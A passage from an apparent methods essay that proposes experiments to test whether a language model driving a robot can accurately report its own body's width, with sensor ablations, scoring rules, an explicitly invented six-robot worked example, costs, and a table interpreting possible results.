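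The team should also remove inputs together to find out whether the model ignores a sensor or can replace it with another. Suppose the average error in width is 6 centimetres with all inputs, and 7 when either wheel speeds or wall contacts are removed. If the error rises to 20 when both are removed, the model was using both, and each could replace the other. If it stays at 7, the model was hardly using them.

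The five kinds of sensor data and the running summary make six inputs, each present or absent, which gives 64 combinations. A standard design needs only 32 of them to estimate the effect of every input and every pair, if the more complicated interactions are small. The prompt should stay the same in every combination tested, with missing readings marked as missing, so that only the data vary.

The recordings can be replayed with different inputs only if the model doesn't steer. If it steers, removing the camera may change its route, so each combination of inputs would need new drives.

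### Scoring the answers

A program can score reports of size by subtracting the measured value from the reported one in each labelled field. It should give the error in centimetres, which matters when judging whether the robot fits through a doorway, and also give the ratio of reported to real size. As ratios, reports of half and twice the real height are both off by a factor of two, whereas their percentage errors are 50% and 100%.

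Form is harder to score because the answers are in words. One solution is a matching task in which a judge sees a description and photographs of all six bodies, then picks the body the description fits best. Guessing would succeed one time in six, and a phrase such as "mobile indoor robot" would do no better because it fits all six. The judges should be people, or a model from a different family, and should not know which robot or condition produced the description. If a model does most of the judging, people should also judge a sample to check its accuracy.

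Each run must count as one result, however many answers it contains, because successive answers in a run depend on one another. Runs with the same body are also related. Martorell and Bianchi had 8,000 responses from their models but only 100 conversation topics, and for several of their results they estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole topics. A robot test should resample whole bodies in the same way. Adding more runs with the same six bodies would not make up for having tested so few bodies.

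Before the first drive, the team should publish its plan, including the rules for excluding a run, such as one in which a battery failed. Afterwards, it should publish every run, with the raw answers and the number of runs excluded.

### An invented example with six bodies

Suppose a laboratory does ten runs with each body, including wall contacts, and examines the model's reports of width. All the numbers here are invented. In every run, the model gives a range of 12 centimetres either side of its estimate. Without sensor data, it always answers 50 centimetres.

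| Body | Real width (cm) | Ten reported widths (cm) | Average report | Average error | Ranges containing the real width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small round robot | 30 | 30, 30, 35, 35, 35, 35, 40, 40, 40, 40 | 36 | 6 | 10 |
| Research platform | 50 | 40, 40, 45, 45, 45, 50, 50, 50, 50, 55 | 47 | 4 | 10 |
| Same platform with mast | 50 | 40, 45, 45, 50, 50, 50, 50, 55, 55, 60 | 50 | 4 | 10 |
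| Delivery robot | 60 | 45, 50, 50, 50, 55, 55, 55, 60, 60, 60 | 54 | 6 | 9 |
| Research platform with wide shell | 80 | 45, 45, 45, 50, 50, 50, 50, 50, 55, 60 | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| Large transport robot | 90 | 50, 60, 60, 65, 65, 70, 70, 75, 75, 80 | 67 | 23 | 1 |

The average real width is 60 centimetres. To calculate the slope, the team takes each body's difference from 60, multiplies it by the average report for that body and adds up the results:

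(−30 × 36) + (−10 × 47) + (−10 × 50) + (0 × 54) + (20 × 50) + (30 × 67) = 960

The squares of the six differences add up to 2,400, so the slope is 960 ÷ 2,400 = 0.40. Full tracking would give a slope of 1.

The six averages give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.09 to 0.71, so some tracking is likely but its strength is very uncertain. If the team treated all 60 runs as independent, the interval would misleadingly shrink to 0.31 to 0.49. Even the wider interval is somewhat too narrow, because three of the bodies share a chassis and so are not fully independent.

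The next step is to compare the reports with a baseline, the model's answer without sensor data, which is 50 centimetres for every body. The reports are off by 12.2 centimetres on average and the baseline by 16.7. No other fixed answer would have a smaller average error on these six bodies, so the sensors probably helped. However, all the improvement comes from the small round robot, the delivery robot and the large transport robot. For the platform with the shell, the average error is 30 centimetres with or without sensor data.

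The altered bodies explain the slope. The slope is 0.52 among the four unaltered platforms, but the shell adds 30 centimetres to the real width and only 3 to the average reported width, for a slope of 0.10. The mast also adds 3 centimetres to the reported width, although it should add none. The team therefore has no good evidence that the model registered the shell at all.

The model may have recognised each type of robot and recalled a typical width, or it may have used the wheel speeds, which vary between platforms but not with the shell. Runs without wheel data would help to decide between these explanations. If the slope among the four platforms stayed near 0.52, the first would become more likely.

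Suppose also that the outside volunteers estimate 51 centimetres for the bare platform and 76 for the one with the shell. Their estimate rose by 25 of the 30 centimetres that the shell added, so the log contained the information and the model failed to use it. If neither the volunteers nor the engineer's program had detected the shell, the team would have to improve the sensors before it could draw a conclusion about the model.

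Overall, 40 of the 60 ranges contain the real width, or 67 per cent instead of 90. For the four narrower bodies, 39 of 40 ranges contain it, but only 1 of 20 does for the two wider ones. A warehouse worker who had only used the delivery robot would come to trust its ranges, and would be misled as soon as someone fitted a wide shell.

### Costs and remaining hints

The robots and staff would cost far more than the language model. Dellibarda Varela's thesis budget lists €5,909.70 for the Mecabot Pro, €4,950 for 396 hours of a junior engineer's work, and €48.38 for about 19 million tokens, at €2.50 per million.

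Sixty drives of three and a half minutes take three and a half hours, not counting setup. With one observation per second and 1,500 tokens for each, the main runs would use about 19 million tokens and cost about €47 at the same price. Replaying all 60 recordings in the 32 combinations of inputs would cost about €1,500. A newer model may cost several times as much per token, and a model that steers the robot would need new drives. A small laboratory could save the most by borrowing platforms and testing fewer combinations. It should keep the altered bodies, which need only some foam board and a pole.

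Some hints about the body will remain, because the experimenters have to tell the model what the numbers represent. Even the number of readings per scan could suggest a particular sensor, and so the robots that often carry it. Using the same sensors and data format on all six bodies makes these hints identical for every body. They can then affect the average report, but they can't explain why one robot's report is larger than another's. The runs without sensor data show how much the hints affect the average.

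### Are human-style tests fair to machines?

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues call for evaluations "grounded in the system's own logic rather than in human developmental trajectories". They have a point about mirror tests and stages of childhood, since a robot without a camera can't recognise its reflection even if it can report its own width correctly. The proposed test avoids most of the problem because it requires only a correct answer about a measurable body, not a human way of sensing or developing.

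In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) offer a fuller alternative to comparing systems with humans. They would ask, "What needs to be there for the system to do x?" They define awareness as the ability to process, store and use information for goal-directed action, and leave consciousness aside. In their view, an evaluation should suit the system's own field of work, measure several abilities separately, apply to groups as well as single machines, and predict performance on tasks.

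This supports keeping the results for accuracy, tracking and practical use separate instead of combining them into a single self-awareness score. It also means the required precision depends on the job. A delivery robot may need to know its width to within two centimetres, while a machine that works in open fields may hardly need to know it. When a group of robots carries a long pipe, the relevant width is that of the whole group, which can't be determined from any one robot's dimensions.

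Abbo, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Definition of Awareness for Embodied AI*, list six conditions for calling a system aware of something: access to information about it, attention to it, integration of the information, action in response, coherent decisions and an explanation based on verifiable data. They acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence for the definition yet. The list is useful for testing a robot's report of its own width because it requires the robot to act on that information, not just give the correct number. Coherence should be interpreted carefully, because a model that always answers 50 centimetres is coherent even if its body is a different width. The conditions also don't include a comparison between different bodies, so a laboratory that adopted them would still need the altered robots.

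### What each result would allow

The table assumes that the engineer's program could calculate the size from the logs, except where it states otherwise.

| Pattern of results | Conclusion it allows |
|---|---|
| Small error on one body, slope near 0 across bodies | The prior or the prompt happened to suit that body |
| Reports follow the size in the sample reply | The prompt influences the answer, so the team should remove the sample and repeat the test |
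| Clear slope across platforms, almost no response to the shell or mast | The model recognises types of robot or uses evidence that misses the alteration |
| Clear slope across platforms and alterations, but a constant error | The reports track the body, and users can correct them |
| Slope near 1, small errors and about 90 per cent coverage | The reports are accurate, track the body and come with reliable ranges for bodies like those tested |
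| The program, the volunteers and the model all miss a change | The logs probably lack the information, so the test can't settle whether the model could use it |
| Narrow ranges and no refusals when the logs lack the information | The model doesn't recognise the limits of its evidence |
| Equally good answers in the third person and from closely related models | The model can describe the body from its log, without evidence of privileged access |
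| Better answers than close relatives with the same log, repeated across bodies | Some evidence of privileged access, if differences in general skill can't explain it |
| Accurate reports but poor choices between gaps | The robot doesn't use the reported size properly, or misjudges the gaps |
| Choices that change correctly with the body, but inaccurate reports | The robot has practical body knowledge that its language model can't report |
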